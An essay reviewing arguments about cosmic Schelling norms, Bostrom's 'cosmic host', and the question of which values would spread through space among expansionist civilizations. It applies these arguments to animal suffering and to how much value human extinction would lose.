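Two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but not where or when, will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Such an obvious choice is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) applies the idea to moral questions. Suppose intelligent beings from all kinds of civilizations are asked whether stealing is good or bad. They answer separately, and all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. The answer most of them would give is the cosmic Schelling answer.

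Critch argues that beings from different civilizations would answer "bad" if asked whether theft is good or bad. Anyone who makes plans needs some control over the resources involved, and theft disrupts that control, so most civilizations that last will have some norm against it. Very different minds could find this short argument, whereas it is hard to describe a thriving civilization that openly encourages theft. Each being can therefore expect the others to see that the case against theft is easier to make, and to answer "bad" too. "Bad" here means only that theft counts against an action, other things being equal.

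The norm is also useful at every scale, helping individuals, nations and whole civilizations to live together. Critch calls such norms scale-invariant and expects them to be common in large civilizations because they help civilizations survive and grow. Critch reaches similar conclusions in favour of honesty, healing and mutually beneficial trade, and against lying and killing.

To call something "Schelling-good" is to make a claim about how beings would answer in a guessing game, which Critch warns is very different from calling it good. Beings could give the correct answer without agreeing with it or changing how they behave. In some communities where Critch grew up, everyone would have known that "bad" was the expected answer about premarital sex, but most people were having it anyway.

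The essay doesn't discuss whether suffering is bad, though it comes close when it discusses healing and when it speculates that acknowledging the possibility of morally valuable experiences in AI systems is probably Schelling-good. The essay's kind of argument works less well for suffering than for theft. A civilization whose citizens are in constant agony will probably do badly, which is a simple argument against making citizens suffer. But humans have become richer and more numerous while farming billions of animals, so a civilization can evidently thrive while causing a great deal of suffering. A commenter on Critch's earlier essay is more hopeful, because they found no human moral philosophy that opposes reducing suffering, except in special cases such as punishment. This is some evidence about humans, but aliens might have other philosophies.

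The norm against theft would probably not protect animals either. Critch defines stealing as something done to agents or systems capable of mutual coordination, and excludes stable predation and parasitism. Chickens can't negotiate with farmers, and modern farming is stable.

One commenter suggested that the cosmic Schelling answer would even allow the strong to exploit powerless sentient beings. Critch disagreed, though less confidently than he did about theft, arguing that sentient beings would want a kind of insurance against becoming powerless themselves. Suppose exploiting weaker beings makes a civilization 1% richer, and it has a 5% chance of one day falling under a power that would take everything it has. If a norm of mercy would reliably restrain that power, the civilization should give up the 1%. But people usually insure themselves only against dangers they face, and a civilization's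 citizens might be conquered but won't become chickens. They might therefore be satisfied with a norm that protects conquered peoples and leaves chickens out.

### Which population to imagine

Several commenters objected that the cosmic Schelling answer depends on who is in the population. One, who has lived in Paris most of their life, would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame instead of the Eiffel Tower. When this commenter asked Google's Gemini model the same question, it chose the tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French.

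In another comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagined a civilization of countless agents that all serve one central superintelligence, which took over its planet by conquest or the threat of conquest. These agents would shut each other down and take each other's resources whenever that was efficient. They might consider stealing good, or it might never occur to them to ask whether it is right or wrong. Another commenter added that if we weight the population by resources, we should give more weight to bacteria and to single agents that have consumed their home planets.

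Critch proposes a way to make the choice of population less arbitrary. We start with a population that seems broad to us, ask its members which populations seem broad to them, average their answers, and repeat. Critch thinks "stealing is bad" would probably survive this process. But a commenter worries that beings who count only their own kind would come to dominate the average. If half the population gives both groups equal weight and the other half counts only its own kind, the open-minded group's share falls to 25% after one round, 12.5% after two, and less than 0.1% after nine. Critch answers that civilizations survive better when their members take account of each other, so self-centred beings should be less successful. That seems right for a society of many independent individuals, but less clear for a planet run by a single mind.

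### The cosmic host

The most powerful beings in existence may already have their own norms. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) calls these beings the "cosmic host" and suggests that they could be civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, gods, or the creators of a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

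Members of the host might come to want the same things because similar forces shaped their development. Or they might want different things but still coordinate, through contact or by predicting each other's choices. Both routes could produce cosmic norms, but only the first would be convergence on values.

Bostrom thinks we would have both selfish and moral reasons to respect these norms. The selfish reason is that the host might be able to affect our interests, now or later. To explain the moral reasons, he compares us to a passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open. Even if the passenger is strong enough to insist on closing it, there may be a moral reason to leave it open. And if there are objective moral truths, the host may well know more about them than we do.

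How much these norms would protect welfare depends on whose preferences count. Bostrom lists several possible rules, including one vote per person, one per civilization and one per unit of energy, and says we shouldn't insist on whichever seems fairest to us. In the earlier example of 1,000 civilizations, welfarists were 81% of individuals and 30% of civilizations but controlled only 0.85% of resources. They would have far more than the 2.7% they needed to rule out the cruel research station if each person or civilization had a vote, but too little if votes depended on resources. Bostrom allows that the actual norms might reflect power.

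The argument for following cosmic norms needs several assumptions, and each is open to doubt:

- **Similar reasoning.** Aliens have to reason enough like us, and like each other, to strike bargains or predict each other's choices. An octopus is good at solving the problems of its own life, but nothing suggests that it could make a treaty.
- **Wide interests.** They have to care about regions they don't control. Advanced civilizations might instead hide from each other, lose interest in the outside world, or shut down for billions of years until the universe is cold enough to compute more efficiently. If most did, the host would represent only a minority.
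- **Coordination over great distances.** A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and it would be hard to check whether a distant partner was keeping its promises.
- **Authority.** If one power is so strong that it can impose its wishes at almost no cost, its rules are closer to commands than to norms. We might obey out of prudence but have no moral reason to do so.
- **Discovery.** We, or machines we build, have to be able to find out what the norms are. Reasoning alone might not reveal even whether the host exists.

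Bostrom says the host may care about nonhuman animals, but doesn't argue that it does. Animals on Earth have no vote under most of the rules he lists. Even if each animal counted as a person, someone else would have to cast its vote.

### Protecting those who cannot bargain

Beings with no power could still benefit from a bargain if many powerful parties care about them a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that when many people value a good no matter who pays for it, they can gain by agreeing to fund it together. Ending factory farming could be one such good. Suppose that 1,000 powers each have one unit of resources. Each power values its unit at 1 if it spends it on itself, and values any unit spent on protecting animals at only 0.01, whoever spends it. Acting alone, none of them would spend anything on animals. If they all agreed to spend their units on animals,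 each would get 1,000 × 0.01, or 10, instead of 1.

They would need a way to enforce the agreement, since each would do better if it kept its own unit while the others contributed theirs. They would also need enough members who care. If only 50 of the 1,000 did, an agreement among those 50 would give each of them 0.5, less than the 1 each would get by keeping its own unit. At this level of concern, a deal benefits them only if more than 100 of them care. Bargaining can make a weak concern for animals much more effective, but it can't help animals if none of the parties cares about them.

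## Which values would come to control the most resources

When civilizations bargain, those with more resources can usually get more of what they want. Most resources will probably belong to civilizations that spread through space, and a value that is common among civilizations overall may be rare among those that spread. Suppose there are 10,000 civilizations and 3,000 of them are welfarist. If one in 1,000 welfarist civilizations spreads, but one in 100 of the others does, then 3 welfarist civilizations and 70 others will spread. Welfarists would be 30% of all civilizations but only 4% of those that spread. If the two rates were swapped, welfarists would be 81% of those that spread (30 out of 37).

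Any guess about these rates has to rely on astronomical models, comparisons with natural selection, and reasoning about how agents with different values would compete.

### How far civilizations might spread

The best-known model of expansionist civilizations starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that life has to pass several "hard steps" before it produces a civilization. Each step is so unlikely that most planets become uninhabitable before life completes it. With *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. If *n* is six, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. If their planets are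 habitable, most civilizations should appear in the distant future.

Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that expansionist civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising. If so, any civilization that finds empty space around it must have appeared early.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses the timing of events on Earth to estimate how many unlikely "hard steps" life must pass through to produce an expansionist civilization. It estimates how often these civilizations appear by assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin. It infers that they spread at nearly the speed of light because we see no aliens. We would probably see the huge regions changed by slower civilizations, but fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them coming. On these assumptions, expansionist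 civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Because other researchers have challenged the idea of hard steps, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a simpler model without them. Each galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching self-spreading machines, which then travel outwards at a fixed speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, the machines would have filled half of the universe by now if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. At nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. We can't determine from the model whether anyone has launched such machines. But in this model, expansionist values could be very rare and still determine what happens to most galaxies.

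### Doubts about the model

Critics writing in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* deny that our early arrival is evidence for the model. To treat it as evidence, we would have to imagine knowing which stars will have habitable planets, and for how long, without knowing when we live. No one has been in that position, so it is unclear what odds we should have assigned to the model before learning the date. The critics also argue that if expansionist civilizations fill the universe and last for ages, most observers will belong to one and live much later than we do. Our not being among them would then count against the model.

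The model also has to assume that civilizations spread fast, last for a very long time, visibly change the regions they take, and prevent others from arising there. The critics suggest that a civilization hoping to coexist with its neighbours might avoid visible changes, which could attract enemies or ruin places that others want. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that the empty sky is evidence against conspicuous civilizations but doesn't rule out the quiet spread of machines. If expansion is hard to see, we can infer little from the empty sky about how fast it happens.

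The critics quote Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent weapons capable of it, so only those that had learned to live with others would survive long enough to settle a galaxy. If this is right, selection favours peaceful civilizations, though not necessarily kind ones. But almost all aggressive civilizations would have to destroy themselves to keep the rest from controlling much of space. If just one survived per million galaxies, the survivors could together still take a large share.

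### Whether minding suffering slows a civilization down

Buhler argues that some values promote expansion more than others. This applies both to civilizations competing with each other for space and to groups within a civilization competing to control its expansion. Buhler expects the competition within civilizations to have more effect, unless something such as a powerful AI fixes a civilization's values early on.

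Buhler thinks that values that include concern about suffering are especially likely to lose the competition for resources. Suppose two groups both value pleasure, but only one minds suffering. The fastest way to expand would create 1,000 units of pleasure and 200 of suffering, perhaps because it relies on machines that learn through pain. A slower way would create 980 units of pleasure and 10 of suffering. The group that counts only pleasure chooses the fast way, which scores 1,000 rather than 980. The other group subtracts suffering from pleasure, so it chooses the slow way, which scores 970 rather than 800. The group that doesn't mind suffering therefore spreads faster, although neither group values expansion for its own sake.

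Some civilizations that care about suffering might not expand at all. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik (2013) compares settling space to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about a happy city that depends on the misery of one child. He argues that the risk of creating astronomical suffering outweighs the benefits of a future in space. A civilization that agreed with him would leave the resources of other galaxies to civilizations that did expand.

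Impartial welfarists care about both happiness and suffering, but competition for resources selects against only the concern about suffering. A civilization that values happiness has a reason to expand, since each new galaxy has room for more happy beings. Competition could therefore leave most resources with civilizations that value happiness but care little about suffering.

### What caution would cost

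The researcher Carl Shulman argues that values need not affect the speed of expansion much. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations, the Eudaimonians, who want to create many rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand just as the Locusts do until they have reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start to create happy lives. Their probes would have to carry instructions for this, but these would take up a tiny part of the probes' memory. Shulman guesses that the instructions might slow travel by a trillionth, which would leave the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years.

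Even this difference would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals if space were unlimited, but the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after some billions of light-years. The probes' instructions might also mutate like genes as the probes copy themselves, and probes that no longer promoted happiness might then spread faster. Shulman replies that machines can compare spare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

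We can work out what a delay would cost. Suppose two civilizations are a billion light-years apart and both expand at half the speed of light. If they start together, they meet in the middle, and each has a radius of 500 million light-years in the other's direction. If one spends a million years thinking about suffering before it starts, it ends up with 499.75 million light-years. It has lost 0.25 million light-years, or 0.05% of its radius. Travelling more slowly can cost much more:

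| What the cautious civilization does | Radius lost (millions of light-years) | Share of radius lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starts 1 million years late | 0.25 | 0.05% |
| Starts 100 million years late | 25 | 5% |
| Travels 1% slower | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| Travels 20% slower | 56 | 11% |
| Travels half as fast | 167 | 33% |

(These figures ignore the expansion of the universe. If the civilizations are a distance *D* apart and both travel at speed *v*, one that starts a time *d* late ends up with a radius of (*D* − *vd*)/2. If it starts on time but travels at a slower speed *u*, it ends up with *Du*/(*u* + *v*).)

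The same delay matters far more for groups that start close together. If two groups from one civilization set out from stars ten light-years apart, and one waits 20 years, the other will reach the waiting group's star before that group leaves. This supports Buhler's view that competition within a civilization could change its values more than competition between civilizations. But a civilization could prevent such a race by dividing up space before anyone sets out. One commenter on Buhler's essay also doubts that selection within civilizations is strong, because such selection requires many different groups competing over a long time. In our own civilization, the people trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more interested in expansion than average.

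Buhler answers Shulman that people who care about suffering can't postpone everything. They would need to plan how to avoid terrible wars before they met anyone, and check whether their probes could suffer before building billions of them. They would also have more to fear from a change in their values, since descendants who came to enjoy cruelty could do enormous harm. They could take most of these precautions before departure, when even a million-year delay would matter little against a distant rival. The serious difficulty would be a technology that is faster because it makes something suffer, since giving it up would slow them for the whole journey. Shulman thinks probes would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for the computing that might produce suffering.

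### Rivals who burn what they take

Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025) examines where this defence could fail. Shulman's argument is an instance of what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do. For example, a utilitarian and a machine that maximizes paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they make with them.

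The assumption is less safe when the competitor is what Carlsmith calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Neither a utilitarian nor the paperclip maker would do this, because both want to use the galaxy for something. They could agree not to waste galaxies in a race against each other, but they couldn't make that deal with a locust, because it wants to burn galaxies.

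In the earlier example, travelling 1% slower than a rival reduces the radius by only 0.5%. The larger loss would be everything on the locusts' side of the border, which they would have burned. If attacking is easier than defending, the locusts might not stop at the border, and civilizations that wanted to keep their galaxies would have to spend much of their wealth on weapons. Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows whether defenders would have the advantage in space, though some people have confidently told him they would. One commenter on his talk estimates that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, and thinks serious precautions would be necessary if defence proved difficult.

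Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values could be a handicap. Some agents refuse to lie or break promises. Some have vulnerable people to protect, while a rival made of machines has none. An agent that doesn't care what its descendants value doesn't need to use resources to control them, and one that doesn't consider whether its methods are cruel can act sooner. The usual remedy is to restrict competition so that ruthless groups can't form or can't win, but this requires someone with great power over everyone else.

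The physicist David Deutsch is more hopeful, arguing that a society can keep making discoveries only if it tolerates criticism and corrects its mistakes. Civilizations that master space should therefore have corrected many of their moral mistakes too. Free criticism does seem to help science, but humans made rapid scientific progress while factory farming spread. A civilization of machines might also inherit all the technology it needed and have no further use for criticism.

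### Patience and the long term

In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that competition might also favour altruists. Most people would rather consume something now than later, so those who are willing to wait can invest and grow richer than others. Altruists have an extra reason to wait, because a larger fortune will eventually help more people. They might also have more children for similar reasons.

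Even a small difference in how much groups save could greatly change their shares of wealth over time. Suppose altruists own 1% of a civilization's wealth and save more than everyone else, so that their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. They would own half of all wealth after about 470 years and 99% after about 940.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that patience can serve any goal. A dynasty that wants to cover a galaxy with shrines to its founder can save as diligently as altruists can. If both started with the same wealth and saved at the same rate, they would stay equally rich. People who want a million years of pleasure for themselves also have a reason to save. Selection for patience could therefore remove short-sighted people and leave the balance between altruists and patient egoists unchanged.

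It also needs time, and altruists won't have had 470 years to grow rich if a civilization divides up the galaxies within a few decades of inventing advanced AI. Shulman's argument is also limited, because it shows how patient welfarists could keep up with rivals but not that patient agents would be welfarists.

### Who would shape an expanding civilization

A spacefaring civilization might spread the values of very few people, whom Riché calls its shapers. They are the smallest group whose characteristics would let us predict the civilization's effects 80% as well as if we knew those of all its members. On Earth, they might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top 10,000 if control is less concentrated.

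Riché argues that shapers on different planets would resemble each other because they would have won a similar series of contests:

1. The kinds of life that produce civilizations soonest take most of the available space. Riché expects them to be based on carbon and water.
2. They arise mainly on planets with suitable conditions, such as a size that allows both a stable atmosphere and moving continents.
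3. One intelligent species comes to dominate its planet.
4. Regions with good farmland, energy and trade routes pull ahead.
5. So do countries whose institutions reward invention.
6. Companies that can cheaply sell digital products to everyone grow richest and build the first superintelligent machines.
7. A few individuals gain control over what those machines do.

The early contests depend on physics and chemistry, which are the same everywhere, but the later ones come largely from Earth's recent history. A species that lived in a single enormous colony, for example, might have neither countries nor companies.

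Even if all seven contests happened everywhere, it isn't clear that they would favour concern for suffering. Riché expects shapers to be intelligent, wealthy, good at working in teams and probably keen on power or status. None of these traits makes someone care about animal suffering or stops them from caring. A civilization could have millions of citizens who agreed with Śāntideva and still send out machines that followed the wishes of a few executives. If shapers were similar everywhere, expansionist civilizations would be more alike, but we would need other evidence to predict their values.

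### What this implies for human extinction

Suppose that after human extinction, other civilizations would take a share *r* of the resources humanity would have used and produce *q* times as much value per unit as we would. The share of value lost through extinction is then 1 − *rq*, assuming that humanity's future would have been good overall.

| | *q* = −0.5 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.95 | *q* = 1.3 |
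|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1 | 105% | 95% | 90.5% | 87% |
| *r* = 0.8 | 140% | 60% | 24% | −4% |

For example, if others recovered 80% of the resources and used them half as well as we would, the loss would be 60%. If they used them 95% as well, the loss would be only 24%. If they created more suffering than happiness, *q* would be negative and the loss would exceed 100%. If they did much better than humans, the loss would be negative, meaning the universe would contain more value without us. The calculation covers only these distant resources and leaves out the deaths of everyone alive today, which would be terrible however well another species used the galaxy.

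Estimates of *r* vary widely. Riché's best estimate is that others would take at least 84% of what humanity would have used, so the loss would be at most 16% if *q* were 1. Riché gives extra weight to universes with many civilizations because they contain more exact copies of us, whose choices match ours. People who reject that way of making decisions would probably estimate a lower *r*.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2023 exchange in which MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably give a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth after us, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the star systems we would have settled. Considering only the aliens, and assuming they used the resources as well as we would, the expected loss from our extinction would be 10%. If the new species on Earth would also settle those systems, and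 the two chances were independent, the loss would be 1%.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. In that case *r* is zero and everything is lost if we go extinct. Someone unsure which of them is right should average the two losses. With a 50% chance that we are alone and a 50% chance that *r* is 0.9 and *q* is 1, the expected loss is 55%. So even if we firmly believe that aliens would be as good as humans, extinction is a small expected loss only if we are also confident that they exist and would arrive.

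There is even less evidence about *q*. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) think other civilizations would probably use space worse than our descendants would. Our considered values probably depend partly on human culture and brains, so our descendants are more likely to share them. Buhler replies that this is less true of the civilizations that spread furthest. If competition everywhere removes concern for suffering, the humans and aliens who spread furthest will care equally little about it, and *q* will be close to 1.

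A commenter objects that this requires selection strong enough to give civilizations that start with quite different values nearly the same ones. Another points out that a weaker claim would be enough. If humanity's eventual values are like a random draw from those of all expansionist civilizations, we should expect others to do as well as us on average, even if any particular civilization turns out very different. But humanity isn't a completely random draw from our perspective, since we know that some humans already care about all sentient beings. How much this matters depends on whether such people will have any influence over what our descendants do in space.

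Tomasik thinks humans may be more compassionate than a typical alien species, partly because humans value compassion so much. But he adds that minds modelled on ours might suffer more than alien ones, in ways we would recognise as suffering. A human civilization could therefore care more about suffering than an alien one and still create more of it.

The size of the loss affects which risks deserve most attention. If extinction would lose 24% of the future's value, removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth 0.24% of that value, about as much as making the human future 0.24% better for certain. If no one else would use the resources, removing the same risk is worth 1%. Riché therefore suggests that, if others would take most of the resources and use them about as well, people concerned with the distant future should worry less about whether humanity reaches other stars and more about what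 it would do there. On that view, they might even try to keep an AI with bad goals from leaving the solar system, so that others could have the galaxies it would have taken.
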